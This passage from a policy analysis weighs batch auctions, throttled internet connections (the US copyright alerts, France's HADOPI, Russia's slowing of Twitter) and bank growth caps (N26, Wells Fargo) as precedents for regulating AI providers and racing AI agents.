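Take the market maker from the speed bump example, who offers 1,000 shares at $10.00 when news raises their value to $10.02. This time the market maker fails to update the quote at all, and the exchange holds an auction every 100 milliseconds. These orders take part in the next one:

| Arrival | Trader | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Before the news | Market maker | Sell 1,000 at $10.00 or more |
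| 1 millisecond after | Fast trader | Buy 600 at $10.01 or less |
| 30 milliseconds | Slower trader | Buy 800 at $10.02 or less |
| 50 milliseconds | Pension fund | Buy 400 at $10.03 or less |
| 70 milliseconds | Small investor | Sell 200 at $10.02 or more |
| 90 milliseconds | Insurance company | Sell 500 at $10.03 or more |

To find the clearing price, the exchange adds up how many shares people would buy and sell at each price.

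| Price | Shares wanted | Shares offered | Shares that can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 1,800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $10.01 | 1,800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $10.02 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| $10.03 | 400 | 1,700 | 400 |

The auction clears at $10.02, where supply equals demand, and everyone who trades gets that price. The market maker receives $10.02 a share, though it asked for only $10.00. The fast trader buys nothing because it bid too little, even though its order arrived first. In continuous trading, it would have bought 600 shares at $10.00 and made $12.

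The fast trader could have matched the slower one's bid of $10.02, but would then have paid what the shares were worth and made no profit. A common interval therefore makes traders compete on price instead of speed. If buyers want more shares at the clearing price than sellers offer, the exchange can divide the available shares in proportion to order size, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026).

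A speed advantage still helps when news arrives just before an auction closes. Suppose one trader is 0.1 milliseconds faster than another. If the news comes at a random moment, the faster trader makes an auction that the slower one misses only when the news arrives within one particular 0.1-millisecond window of the 100-millisecond interval, which happens in 0.1 ÷ 100 = 0.1 percent of intervals. If being first is worth $20 in continuous trading, this lead is worth about 2 cents per race in the batch market, which would hardly cover the cost of a microwave link.

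*Libra* (2019), a study of fairer ways to match orders, gives the general formula. If the interval is *L* and one trader is *d* slower than another, both end up in the same auction with probability (*L* − *d*) ÷ *L*. With an interval of 2 milliseconds and a lag of 1 millisecond, the probability is only one half. The interval therefore has to be much longer than the differences in speed between traders for them to usually end up in the same auction.

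### Measuring the races in London

Ordinary market records do not show races, because they leave out failed orders. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to get the missing messages from the London Stock Exchange. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) analysed about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015, covering the shares of Britain's 350 largest listed companies.

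An episode counted as a race when at least two participants tried to trade against or withdraw the same quote, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. Their messages also had to arrive too close together for the second participant to have been reacting to the first. The cutoff depended on how quickly the exchange was responding and was never more than half a millisecond.

Shares in the largest 100 companies each averaged 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often led by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The races took up about 0.0001 percent of the trading day but accounted for 22 percent of trading in these shares. Six firms together won 82 percent of races. They were also the main losers, as one would expect if a few firms have similar equipment and chance often decides between them.

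The average race was worth only about £2. Total race profits were 0.53 basis points of the value of all trading outside races, or about 53 pence on a £10,000 trade. Since investors paid an average effective spread of slightly over 3 basis points, Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating the races would make trading about 17 percent cheaper. The estimate assumes that market makers would pass on everything they saved, and it ranges from 7 to 42 percent under stricter and looser definitions of a race.

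Aquilina and colleagues also put the profits at stake in trading races on the world's stock exchanges at roughly $5 billion for 2018 (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion). They applied London's rate of profit to trading elsewhere, although other countries' markets differ in ways that affect racing. The estimate leaves out futures, currencies and bonds. Society's loss is what firms spend to win these profits, not the profits themselves, since part of that money only moves from slower traders to faster ones.

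### Taiwan's switch to continuous trading

The Taiwan Stock Exchange provided a rare test of the reverse change on 23 March 2020, when it replaced auctions every five seconds with continuous trading. It kept auctions only for the open and the close. The exchange expected the change to improve efficiency and transparency, according to its newsletter, The Taiwan Monthly.

In *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (2021), Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko studied the 100 largest companies on the exchange. The switch coincided with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, so they compared each company with a similar one in South Korea, which had responded to the virus in much the same way. They also left February, March and April out of their main comparison.

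The cost of adverse selection rose from 4.66 to 8.43 basis points. Market makers' other costs and profits fell from 17.73 to 15.07, perhaps because they could now resell shares immediately instead of waiting for the next auction. The total rose by about 1.1 basis points. After allowing for changes in Korea, Indriawan and colleagues found that adverse selection rose 36.4 percent and effective spreads rose 5.1 percent. Costs rose mainly in the most traded shares. In the least traded third, the two effects cancelled out.

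Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion about the same event. It reports narrower spreads, 18 percent less volatility, and more than twice as many shares on offer. Citadel Securities is one of the world's largest trading firms and has an interest in continuous trading. The academic study has a weakness too, because auctions have no running quotes and Indriawan and colleagues had to infer the spread from the orders left after each auction. Both studies report that trading volume rose, but this does not settle the question because races themselves generate trades.

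The result based on matched Korean companies is the more convincing of the two, and it supports the theory on adverse selection. It is weaker evidence about auctions held every tenth of a second, because Taiwan's interval was fifty times as long. Twu and Wang (2018), in *Call auction frequency and market quality*, found that the market improved when Taiwan's exchange cut its interval in stages from 25 seconds to 5. A long interval lets prices go stale and a very short one leaves room for sniping, so the best length is in between, and Taiwan's five seconds may have been too long.

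Several European exchanges run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading, but these are a poor test of batching. Traders choose which to use, so any difference in costs may come from the kind of traders who choose the auctions.

### Why exchanges have kept continuous trading

One objection is that all traders would wait until the last moment to send their orders, because they learn from other markets during the interval. Exchanges can hide orders until the auction is over, so that nobody gains by waiting to see other bids, but those who wait would still have newer information from other markets. *Clearing time randomization and transaction fees for auction market design* (2024) proposes closing each auction at a random time or charging fees that depend on when an order arrives. In its mathematical model, both reduce the distortion that strategic timing causes.

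Another concern is that switching only one exchange would split the market. Its customers would have to wait while trading continued on other exchanges, and a broker buying on several exchanges could no longer buy on all of them at the same moment. A regulator could avoid this by switching all exchanges at once. *Optimal Rebate Design* (2025) describes research on markets that alternate between continuous trading and auctions, though traders would still race during the continuous sessions.

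With an auction every 100 milliseconds, an order waits 50 milliseconds on average, which an ordinary investor would never notice. The wait is a bigger problem for market makers, who carry the risk of a price change until they can trade again. They would probably charge for that risk, and the charge has to stay below what they save from less sniping.

The exchanges' own incentives may be the largest obstacle. Taiwan's experience suggests that continuous trading increases volume, and exchanges earn fees on volume. According to the investment firm a16z crypto's summary of one of his talks, Budish argues that modern exchanges make most of their money by selling data and fast connections. Either way, an exchange that ended the race would give up revenue, while the savings would go to investors. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) notes that no major exchange has adopted frequent batch auctions.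 In 2021 the SEC approved periodic auctions for BYX, one of Cboe's smaller exchanges, but Cboe planned to keep continuous trading alongside them.

### Which uses of AI are races

Batching can help only if people compete for the same thing and a small lead decides who gets it. This is true for AI agents that buy concert tickets, trade on news, book scarce appointments or bid in online auctions with a fixed closing time, where a last-second bid leaves rivals no time to respond. But someone who asks a model for advice on a tax return loses nothing if another user gets an answer sooner, so making both wait for a common release time would only waste their time.

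When an attacker and a defender are both looking for the same software flaw, they usually find it hours or days apart. A batch interval of one second would almost never change who finds it first, and an interval of a week would leave the defender without answers while attackers used other tools.

Even when AI agents do race, the seller is usually better placed than the AI provider to batch their requests. If a provider released all its answers at the start of each second, an agent with a 10-millisecond lead over a rival on the same service would benefit from that lead in only 1 percent of cases. But the rival may use a different provider, or an open-weight model on its own computers, and would not have to wait at all. A ticket seller receives every request, whichever model wrote it. It could also check whether racing is a problem by examining failed requests, as Aquilina and colleagues did.

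The seller would then need a rule for choosing among the requests in a batch. A clearing price works for shares, but a band that wants its fans to get cheap tickets may prefer a lottery. If 50,000 people each enter once for 5,000 tickets, each has a 10 percent chance. An agent that enters through 100 accounts can expect about ten tickets, so unless the seller verifies customers' identities, a lottery rewards opening many accounts instead of being fast. Extra accounts don't give this advantage in an auction, because the agent pays the clearing price for every ticket it wins.

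Batching would make a poor penalty for an AI provider and a poor safety brake. A ticket seller that batches orders still sells every ticket, and a provider that releases answers once a second can answer as many requests as before. A government should consider batching only if the harm comes from the race to be first, for instance if agents shut ordinary buyers out of a market or companies waste money on tiny gains in speed.

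AI providers already sell batch processing, but for a different purpose. Customers who can wait, often overnight, pay less, and the provider handles their requests when it has spare capacity. They choose the delay, and a competitor who pays full price still gets an answer immediately. Batch processing therefore doesn't make a race fairer, and an agent competing for tickets would not use it.

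## Slowed internet connections as a penalty

Some internet providers and governments have slowed connections as a penalty for breaking rules. American providers agreed to slow service, one household at a time, for customers accused of sharing pirated music and films. Russia slowed Twitter, now called X, for almost all of its users in the country because the company had not deleted posts that the government wanted removed.

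### Six alerts for sharing pirated files

Film studios, record labels and five large American internet providers launched the Copyright Alert System in February 2013. It was a private agreement, and no court or regulator ran it. The studios and labels monitored peer-to-peer networks, where people send files directly to one another, and reported the internet addresses that appeared to share their works. The provider then identified the customer who had been using the address and sent them an alert. Giblin (2014), in *Evaluating Graduated Response*, reviewed this system and similar ones around the world.

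The first two alerts were warnings. Customers had to acknowledge the third and fourth, and agree to stop or to tell other users of the connection to stop. At the fifth alert, the provider could impose a "mitigation measure", such as a slower connection, or waive it once, but at the sixth it had to impose one. Information Today reported that speed cuts were expected to last only two or three days. Alerts within seven days of the previous one did not count, and a year without an alert reset the customer's record.

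This system was a small enforcement pyramid without a credible final sanction. After a second mitigation measure, providers only had to record further reports and share those records with the rights holders. They could close an account under their ordinary terms of service, but the agreement did not require it. A customer who could tolerate a few slow days therefore faced little further penalty from the system itself.

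France adopted a harsher scheme, known as HADOPI after the agency that ran it. Customers received an email, then a registered letter, and after a third allegation the agency could refer them to prosecutors. A judge could impose a fine of up to €1,500 and suspend the connection. Parliament had originally let the agency suspend connections itself, but the Constitutional Council ruled that only a judge could do so.

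The United Kingdom came closest to making slow internet a legal penalty. The Digital Economy Act 2010 allowed the government to order internet providers to take technical measures against repeat copyright infringers, including slowing their connections enough to make file-sharing difficult. First, providers had to spend at least a year sending warning letters, and the communications regulator had to write a code. Disputes about who would pay for the letters delayed them, and the government never used the power.

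### How often the upper steps were reached

| Scheme | Lower steps | Upper steps |
|---|---|---|
| United States, first ten months | About 1.2 million warnings and alerts to acknowledge | About 104,000 mitigation alerts |
| France, September 2010 to July 2013 | 2,004,847 first notices and 201,288 second notices | 710 investigations, 4 trials by September 2013, 1 suspension ordered |
| Ireland, first year of a scheme run by the provider Eircom | About 29,000 letters | About 100 customers due to lose access for a week |
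| United Kingdom | None | None |

Copyright and Technology's *Copyright Alert System Releases First Year Results* (2014) reports that 8 percent of the 1.3 million American alerts were mitigation alerts. Fewer than 3 percent of alerts belonged to the final stage, according to Advanced Television's *Copyright Alert System highlights initial accomplishments*. It is unclear how many of these alerts led to a slower connection, because providers could waive the first measure and could choose others, such as temporarily restricting access.

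A French minister had predicted 1,000 disconnections a day. In three years, the courts ordered only one, for 15 days, and it never took place because the government abolished suspension for that offence in July 2013. Giblin notes that the agency had too few staff to investigate more than a few dozen cases a month. A regulator that wanted to restrict thousands of AI users individually would face the same problem unless it accepted a much less careful procedure.

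### Households that got the wrong penalty

An internet address identifies a connection that several people may share. In the first French case to reach a court, a man was fined €150 over a Rihanna song, although his then wife had admitted using the connection to download music. French prosecutors did not have to prove who had downloaded a file, because failing to secure a connection was also an offence.

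In Ireland, technical errors led Eircom to send infringement notices to 391 customers who had done nothing wrong. The data protection commissioner later ordered Eircom to stop disconnecting people, but the courts overturned the order because the commissioner had not given sufficient reasons.

American customers could ask the American Arbitration Association for a review, but only once a mitigation measure was pending. They had 14 days to apply and paid $35, which was refunded if they won. They had to support one of six permitted defences with evidence, and the reviewer presumed that the rights holders' detection method worked. A customer could avoid a first measure only by overturning at least half of the alerts received so far.

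Customers requested 265 reviews in the first ten months, about one for every 390 mitigation alerts. The Center for Copyright Information's *CCI Provides First Copyright Alert System Progress Report Highlighting Initial Accomplishments* presents the launch as smooth and the system as fair. But the low number of appeals is poor evidence that the alerts were accurate, because many innocent customers would sensibly have waited out two or three slow days rather than pay $35 and spend an evening on paperwork. Reviewers overturned the alert in 47 of the 265 cases, usually because someone else had used the account without permission.

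The same problem would arise if a government ordered AI providers to throttle accounts linked to misuse. A company may have hundreds of employees on one account, and a thief may be using the company's access key. A small penalty makes mistakes less harmful but also less likely to be discovered. A regulator should therefore check a random sample of cases instead of relying on appeals.

### Did the French warnings work?

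The best-known evidence that the French law worked comes from *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (2014), by Danaher, Smith and colleagues. They obtained weekly iTunes sales from the four major record labels for July 2008 to May 2011, and compared France with Britain, Germany, Italy, Spain and Belgium. French sales closely followed the average of the other countries until March 2009, when parliament began a much-publicised debate on the law, and then rose above it. They estimated that the law raised sales of single tracks by 22.5 percent and sales of albums by 25 percent.

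If the law caused the increase, sales should have grown most in the kinds of music that people pirated most. Rap and hip-hop rose by 30 percent relative to the other countries, rock and pop by 17 percent, and a group including classical music and jazz by 7 percent. These estimates fit the prediction, but each one is very uncertain. Danaher and colleagues tested them by pretending that each of the other countries in turn had passed the law. The differences they found there were large enough that the rise in French rap and hip-hop could easily have been chance (p = 0.53). The overall increase was much harder to explain by chance (p = 0.03).

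The timing also limits what we can learn from the study about penalties. Sales rose 18 months before the agency sent its first notice, and no court had punished anybody by the time the data ended. People's behaviour therefore changed because of publicity, education or the fear of a future penalty. The international music industry association, IFPI, paid Danaher to present the results and write a non-technical version, though the research was independent.

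The French newspaper Le Monde offered another explanation, that French people may have been buying more iPhones. It found that iTunes sales tracked French searches for "iPhone" more closely than searches for "HADOPI". Danaher and colleagues replied that iPhone searches had not grown significantly faster in France than in the other countries.

Giblin doubts the result because French recorded music sales as a whole kept falling, by 1 percent in 2009, 3.1 percent in 2010, 2.7 percent in 2011 and 2.9 percent in 2012. This objection is weaker than it seems because digital sales made up only about a fifth of the French market in 2011. If the law had raised all digital sales by 25 percent, the whole market would have been only about 4 percent larger. Most of that gain would have come in 2009, when total sales fell least.

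Other evidence suggests that people mostly changed how they pirated rather than stopping. Researchers at the University of Rennes surveyed 2,000 people by telephone in late 2009, before the notices began, and found a 3 percent increase in piracy overall as users moved to streaming and file-hosting sites. A 2013 government review led by the former television executive Pierre Lescure found that the law might have reduced peer-to-peer piracy, but that users had mostly moved to other illegal sources. In New Zealand, which had a comparable law, peer-to-peer traffic at one provider fell by at least half, while encrypted traffic rose sharply. Researchers suspected that some file-sharing had moved into the encrypted traffic, but they could not show that the law had caused either change.

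### Why few repeat offenders may prove nothing

Giblin shows that HADOPI's low rate of second notices is weak evidence that the notices worked. Supporters often pointed out that only about one in ten people who got a first notice got a second. But if the agency acts on only a small share of the reports it receives, most people who keep pirating will not get a second notice either.

The agency had sent 1,599,847 first notices by February 2013. Giblin assumes that an infringer has a 12 percent chance of receiving a notice in a given period and that nobody changes their behaviour. On those assumptions, about 192,000 people would have received a second notice by July, allowing five months for it to arrive. The agency sent 201,288, slightly more than expected if the warnings had no effect.

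But the notices may still have worked, because the 12 percent is a guess based on the share of allegations that led to a notice. One person can be the subject of many allegations, and the subscriber in the Rihanna case had attracted almost 150. If the true chance was 24 percent, about 384,000 second notices should have gone out, and the actual number would be evidence that nearly half of the recipients had stopped. Only the agency had the data to determine whether the notices worked. A government that throttles AI users and then counts repeat offences would have the same problem unless it knew how many offences went undetected.

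There is even less evidence about the American system. Giblin, writing after its first six months, found no published data on its effect on piracy. Neither the French nor the American evidence isolates the effect of slower connections on users' behaviour.

### The end of the American system

The Copyright Alert System closed on 27 January 2017. Scott (2017) writes in *Media Industry Opts to Pull the Plug on Copyright Alert System* that it was not equipped to deal with hardcore repeat infringers. This is roughly what one would expect, given how mild its final penalty was. The system also covered only peer-to-peer networks, and large providers including Charter, Cox and CenturyLink never joined, according to *Copyright Alert System Shuts Down* (Copyright and Technology, 2017). A determined pirate could therefore avoid it by switching to another method or, in some places, another provider.

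American internet providers now have less reason to revive slowed connections as a penalty. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that a provider is liable for its customers' copyright infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. Continuing to serve customers after being warned about them is not enough.

### How Russia slowed Twitter

On 10 March 2021 Russia's internet regulator, Roskomnadzor, announced that it was slowing Twitter on all mobile services and half of landline services. It said about 3,168 posts containing illegal information were still online, according to Global Voices' *Russian internet regulator Roskomnadzor throttles Twitter loading speeds* (2021). The regulator had also been demanding that social media companies remove material about protests supporting the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. It relied on a 2019 law on the "sovereign internet"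 and amendments passed the month before.

For *Throttling Twitter* (2021), Xue, Ramesh and colleagues worked with Russian activists who had set up a website that downloaded one image from Twitter and another from elsewhere and compared the speeds. Between March and May, the site collected 34,016 measurements showing large slowdowns, from 401 Russian networks.

To check whether Twitter's own servers were causing the slow downloads, the researchers recorded the traffic from a Twitter image download on an unthrottled connection. They replayed the recording between computers in Russia and a server at their own university, then replayed it with every bit reversed, which made the content unrecognisable but left the amount of data unchanged. The original was slow on seven of eight Russian connections, and the scrambled version was not. Something on the route was therefore detecting Twitter traffic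 and slowing it.

The limit was between 130 and 150 kilobits per second. At that speed, the researchers' 383-kilobyte test image would take more than 20 seconds to load, compared with about a third of a second on a 10-megabit connection. The filtering equipment read the name of the website, which browsers normally send unencrypted at the start of a connection, and then discarded any data above the limit.

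Russia had previously left blocking to each internet provider. This time the slowdown worked nearly identically across providers, which suggested that the regulator, Roskomnadzor, controlled the equipment centrally. The same equipment could block websites completely, so the regulator could move from a slowdown to a block without building anything new.

### Unrelated websites and misleading descriptions

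At first the equipment slowed every website whose name contained "t.co", the address Twitter uses for shortened links. This included "microsoft.com" and "reddit.com". Roskomnadzor corrected the rule after more than 24 hours. A similar rule kept slowing any address that ended in "twitter.com", including unrelated sites, until early April.

Several Russian government websites also went offline on the first day. Global Voices (2021) reports that officials blamed a technical fault at the state-owned provider Rostelecom, while commentators suspected the new restrictions were the cause. Later in March, another provider, OBIT, reportedly had to bypass the filtering equipment to restore its service.

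Xue and colleagues found that the slowed addresses included one that delivers code Twitter needs to work, although Roskomnadzor said that only audio, video and graphics were affected. Without independent measurements, users would have had trouble disproving Roskomnadzor's claim.

Slowdowns are easier to deny than blocks because they look like ordinary bad service. *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025) lists the symptoms as delays, lost data and unsteady connections, all of which also occur when a network is busy. Even specialists cannot always tell the difference. On one Russian mobile network, all uploads already ran at about 130 kilobits per second, so Xue and colleagues could not tell whether Twitter uploads were being slowed as well. They also had to test from inside Russia, because connections started from abroad did not trigger the limit.

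Xue and colleagues describe the Twitter case as the first large-scale use of throttling to censor a particular service, and contrast it with Iran, which had slowed all internet traffic during political unrest. Finkel (2021), in *Throttling*, disputes that the technique was new and says Iran had used a very similar one almost a decade earlier. Slowdowns are hard to detect, so it is difficult to know how common they were before 2021.

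### Did the pressure on Twitter work?

Twitter began to remove posts faster. On 5 April Roskomnadzor acknowledged this but extended the slowdown until 15 May and threatened to block the service after that. Twitter eventually removed 91 percent of the material the regulator had demanded it take down. On 17 May the regulator restored normal speeds on landlines but kept the limit on mobile services.

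The slowdown probably helped make Twitter comply, but Twitter was also facing a threatened block and a fine of 8.9 million roubles. Xue and colleagues say its compliance proves that throttling succeeded as a censorship technique, though the case cannot show how much a slowdown would achieve without a more severe threat behind it. The enforcement pyramid gives a reason to think the threat mattered.

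The partial easing also fits the pyramid, since the regulator rewarded cooperation but kept part of the limit in place until it got the rest of what it wanted. But when a slowdown gets a regulator most of what it wants, the regulator also learns to use it again. On 24 May, a week after easing the limit on Twitter, Roskomnadzor gave Google 24 hours to delete banned content and threatened to slow its traffic.

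Users could get around the slowdown with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides the sites a person visits from the local provider. Xue and colleagues thought that only technically skilled users would adopt most of the other methods they tested. Evasion weakens the pressure on the company because its most determined users stay, but it does little to keep the casual users who give up when pages load slowly.

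### From slowing to blocking

Russia slowed Twitter again on 26 February 2022, two days after it invaded Ukraine. By 4 March, internet providers had switched to blocking Twitter and had begun to block Facebook too, according to OONI's *New blocks emerge in Russia amid war in Ukraine* (2022). The slowdown lasted less than a week, too short for much negotiation, and was more a step towards the block than an alternative to it.

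YouTube became slow across Russia in the summer of 2024. Rostelecom blamed Google for neglecting its equipment in the country, and Google denied responsibility. In late July the politician Alexander Khinshtein, who chaired the information policy committee in the lower house of parliament, said that YouTube speeds on computers would soon fall by up to 70 percent. He called the slowdown a step against YouTube's management rather than its Russian users, but it kept those users from watching videos.

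In August 2025 Roskomnadzor restricted voice calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, saying that criminals used the calls for fraud. In February 2026 Russia slowed Telegram and blocked WhatsApp, while promoting a state-backed messaging service called Max. A slowdown can succeed without changing the foreign company's behaviour if the government wants people to move to a service it controls.

These cases do not prove that slowdowns inevitably lead to blocks, because Russia was at war and had been tightening its control of the internet for years. But a slowdown can make a later block easier, because some users will have left and the equipment will already be in place.

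### Slowing the user or slowing the firm

| | American alerts | French notices | Russia and Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers | The accused customer's household | The accused customer's household | Twitter's Russian users, and through them Twitter |
| Who decides | The internet provider, using the industry's evidence | A judge | Roskomnadzor |
| Warning | At least four alerts | Two notices | Removal demands to Twitter; users learned on the day |
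| Independent review before the penalty | Yes, for $35 | Yes, in court | None |
| End | A short period that the provider sets | A fixed term | When Roskomnadzor is satisfied |

Slowing individual users' connections makes sense if they are the ones breaking the rule, but the authority then has to identify them and hear their objections. France almost never reached the upper steps of its escalating penalties because it held proper hearings. The American system reached them far more often by using a quick private procedure and a small penalty.

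Slowing a whole service is much easier to administer because only one company is involved. The slowdown first affects customers who have done nothing wrong, and it affects the company only if they complain, use the service less or leave. It might hurt an AI provider more than it hurt Twitter, since many of the provider's customers pay and can move to a competitor. But a fine takes money from the company directly, so a slowdown needs further justification, such as reducing the harm that prompted the penalty.

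A government order to slow down an AI provider would be much easier to abuse if it were secret. AI services already slow down when demand is high, so customers could not tell an official restriction from a shortage of chips. The order should therefore state publicly which services it covers, how much it slows them, its legal basis and when it ends. The company should be able to challenge it in court, and customers who rely on the service for safety should be able to ask for an exemption.

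Outsiders should also be able to check the slowdown. An inspector could adapt the replay test for AI by sending identical requests through a restricted account and an exempt one at the same moment, when demand on the service is the same for both. A difference in speed would then probably come from the restriction. This test would reveal added latency or a limit on each account, but not a cut in the provider's total output.

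The "t.co" mistake shows that a rule for choosing which requests to slow can affect the wrong ones. A rule that slowed every request containing the word "exploit" would affect historians writing about exploited workers and miss attackers who used another word. The provider could test such a rule on past requests, then introduce it for a small share of users. Roskomnadzor imposed its rule across the whole country at once and found the error only after it had slowed unrelated websites for a day.

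## Growth caps on banks

Bank regulators can forbid a bank to grow until it repairs its controls. Unlike slowing a whole service, as Russia did with Twitter, this restrains the company without making existing users wait. A growth cap is the closest precedent for limiting the volume of an AI service while the provider fixes a fault.

Regulators commonly cap the growth of banks that are short of capital, according to Washington consultant Karen Petrou in American Banker's *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?* The caps on the German bank N26 and the American bank Wells Fargo were unusual because regulators imposed them over poor internal controls.

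### N26's monthly limit on new customers

N26 is a Berlin bank that people use through a phone app. By 2021 it was signing up about 170,000 new customers a month, and its checks on them had not kept up. That May, BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, ordered it to improve its customer checks and IT monitoring to prevent money laundering, and appointed a special commissioner to monitor its progress. In June BaFin fined the bank €4.25 million for filing many reports of suspicious transactions late.

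The growth cap of 5 October limited N26 to 50,000 new customers a month across all the countries where it operated, and to €500 million in exposures secured by mortgages. According to BaFin's *N26 Bank GmbH* (2021), the bank's rapid growth caused weaknesses in how it managed its computer systems and outside contractors, and slower growth would free resources for identifying customers and monitoring their transactions. Freeing those resources is a good reason to cap new customers, since each one adds work for a department that is already behind.

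N26 could now accept only three in ten of the people it had been signing up, and it started a waiting list. According to Vixio, the bank later said it had fixed the IT and outsourcing problems and that the October order had expired, but BaFin kept the cap because of the money-laundering problems. BaFin raised the limit to 60,000 in December 2023 and removed it on 1 June 2024. Banking Dive reports that BaFin could reimpose the cap until the end of that year, and that a monitor stayed at the bank.

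At its old pace, N26 would have signed up about 5.3 million people in the 31 months from November 2021 to May 2024. The cap on new customers allowed about 1.6 million, 3.7 million fewer. Many of those 3.7 million would never have earned the bank much. In 2022 it could accept 600,000 new customers, but the number of customers who brought in revenue rose by only 300,000, to 4 million.

Valentin Stalf, N26's chief executive, put the damage at "billions of euros", because the bank's valuation fell when it could not grow. That may overstate the cap's effect, since he had no reason to guess low and investors marked down many young financial companies in those years anyway. N26 also spent more than €100 million on compliance and related infrastructure and staff, over twenty times the 2021 fine. But the cap does not seem to have ruined the bank's prospects, since Finextra reports that later in 2024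 it was signing up more than 200,000 customers a month.

It is less clear that the cap made N26 a well-run bank. In May 2024, shortly before the cap ended, BaFin fined the bank another €9.2 million for persistently late reports of suspicious activity in 2022, when the cap was in force all year. A special audit in 2024 and a review of that year's accounts found serious deficiencies, including in how the bank managed risk and handled complaints. Bloomberg's *N26 Hit With BaFin Monitor in Fresh Setback for Digital Lender* (2025) reports that BaFin responded in December 2025 with new business restrictions and another monitor. The restrictions included limits on new business in the Netherlands, according to the Irish Examiner's *German regulator tightens oversights on N26 bank after compliance lapses*. BaFin may have lifted the cap too early, or N26 may have fixed its defences against money laundering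 while other controls stayed weak.

### Seven years at the same size

In 2016 the public learned that employees trying to meet sales targets at Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. Scandals over car loans and mortgages followed. On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond the $1.95 trillion in assets it held at the end of 2017. Existing customers were supposed to notice little change. According to the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), the bank could still accept deposits and make consumer loans.

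The Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's growth using its general power to issue cease-and-desist orders under section 8(b) of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act. Wells Fargo consented to the order and gave up its right to a hearing and court review, so no court had to decide whether weak risk management justifies capping a bank's growth. David Zaring, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told American Banker that a regulator could make the same case against any financial institution at any time.

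The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) set out how the cap would end:

1. Within 60 days, Wells Fargo had to submit plans for better oversight by its board and better control of risk.
2. The Federal Reserve had to accept the plans in writing.
3. Wells Fargo had to adopt and implement them, and outside experts acceptable to the Federal Reserve had to review the result.
4. The Federal Reserve had to confirm in writing that the bank had met all the conditions.

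The order set a deadline of 30 September 2018 for the outside review, and executives told investors they expected to finish the work that year. The Federal Reserve rejected their plans several times. A new chief executive, Charlie Scharf, submitted another plan in 2020 and the outside review in 2024, according to InvestmentNews' *Fed ends Wells Fargo's asset cap restriction, opening long-blocked path to growth* (2025). The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the cap on 3 June 2025, after also making its own assessment. The rest of the order lasted until March 2026 because it required a second outside review of whether the improvements worked.

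Wells Fargo had a lot to fix in the seven years it took to repair its controls. Levitt's *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment* describes a manager who looked into a complaint about an out-of-date balance and found a heap of unopened deposit bags in a branch closet. The bank had no adequate system for ensuring that staff processed such deposits quickly, and it had thousands of other procedures to check for similar gaps. An earlier, much narrower restriction had worked faster. In 2016 Wells Fargo twice failed a review of its plan for winding itself down in a crisis, and the authorities barred it from some acquisitions and from opening international units. It submitted an acceptable plan within months.

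### A penalty that grows every year

Bloomberg estimated that the cap had cost Wells Fargo about $4 billion in profit by August 2020, $36 billion by February 2025 and $39 billion by June 2025. By comparison, the bank paid $3 billion to settle Justice Department and Securities and Exchange Commission investigations of its sales practices.

These estimates assume that the bank would otherwise have grown as fast as its competitors and earned a similar return on the extra assets. InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard* (2020) cautions that it might have grown more slowly or earned less, . This is quite plausible for a bank in the middle of several scandals. The cap also did not always limit the bank's growth. More than five years after it was imposed, Scharf said it was "not a material limitation" at the time, because of trends in deposits and loan demand, though he expected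 it to become one again.

Even with these doubts, the growth in the estimates makes sense. Suppose rival banks grow 5 percent a year and profits rise in proportion. The annual profit that a bank loses by not growing is 5 percent of its original profit after one year and 41 percent after seven. The total loss is about 15 percent of one year's original profit after two years and 155 percent after seven, so a cap that lasts three and a half times as long costs the bank about ten times as much.

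Becker's condition for deterrence is hard to apply here, as it is with a slowdown, because nobody knows the size of the penalty when the regulator imposes it. Federal Reserve officials did not expect the cap to last so long. According to Levitt, they mostly wanted the full attention of a bank obsessed with growth.

The cap frightened other banks. In October 2024 an analyst asked Citigroup's chief executive whether the bank was under a secret asset cap. She gave a vague answer, and the bank's shares had fallen 5 percent by the time she denied it. The same month, another US regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, capped TD Bank's American retail business at $434 billion after investigations into money laundering.

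### Who else felt the Wells Fargo cap

*Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead* reports that other large US banks expanded their assets by between 18.5 and 141.8 percent from the end of 2017 to early 2025. Siddharth Vij, a finance professor at the University of Georgia and co-author of a study of the cap, estimates that Wells Fargo lost deposits equal to 2.2 percent of all US bank deposits because of it. He told Muccigrosso (2025), in *What's next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends?*, that the bank kept households and small customers but gave up larger corporate deposits, many of them to regional banks. Corporate deposits often exceed the amount the government insures, so companies may withdraw them quickly if they lose confidence in a bank. The Federal Reserve's cap may therefore have moved some risk to other banks.

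Borrowers suffered most visibly in the pandemic. In April 2020 the government began lending to small businesses through banks, and Wells Fargo received more than 170,000 expressions of interest in two days. It calculated that it could lend only $10 billion before reaching the cap. On 8 April the Federal Reserve agreed not to count these emergency loans toward the cap. The first $349 billion of government money ran out days later, and by then Wells Fargo had arranged only about $120 million in loans. The cap may not explain all of that shortfall, but the Federal Reserve had to write an exemption during the emergency because it had not prepared one in advance.

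### How the banks made room

Wells Fargo began by cutting $15 billion of deposits from financial institutions in the first quarter of 2018, according to *Wells Fargo cuts deposits to meet Fed order*. Banks usually pay higher interest on these deposits, so losing them cost less than losing ordinary savers' deposits.

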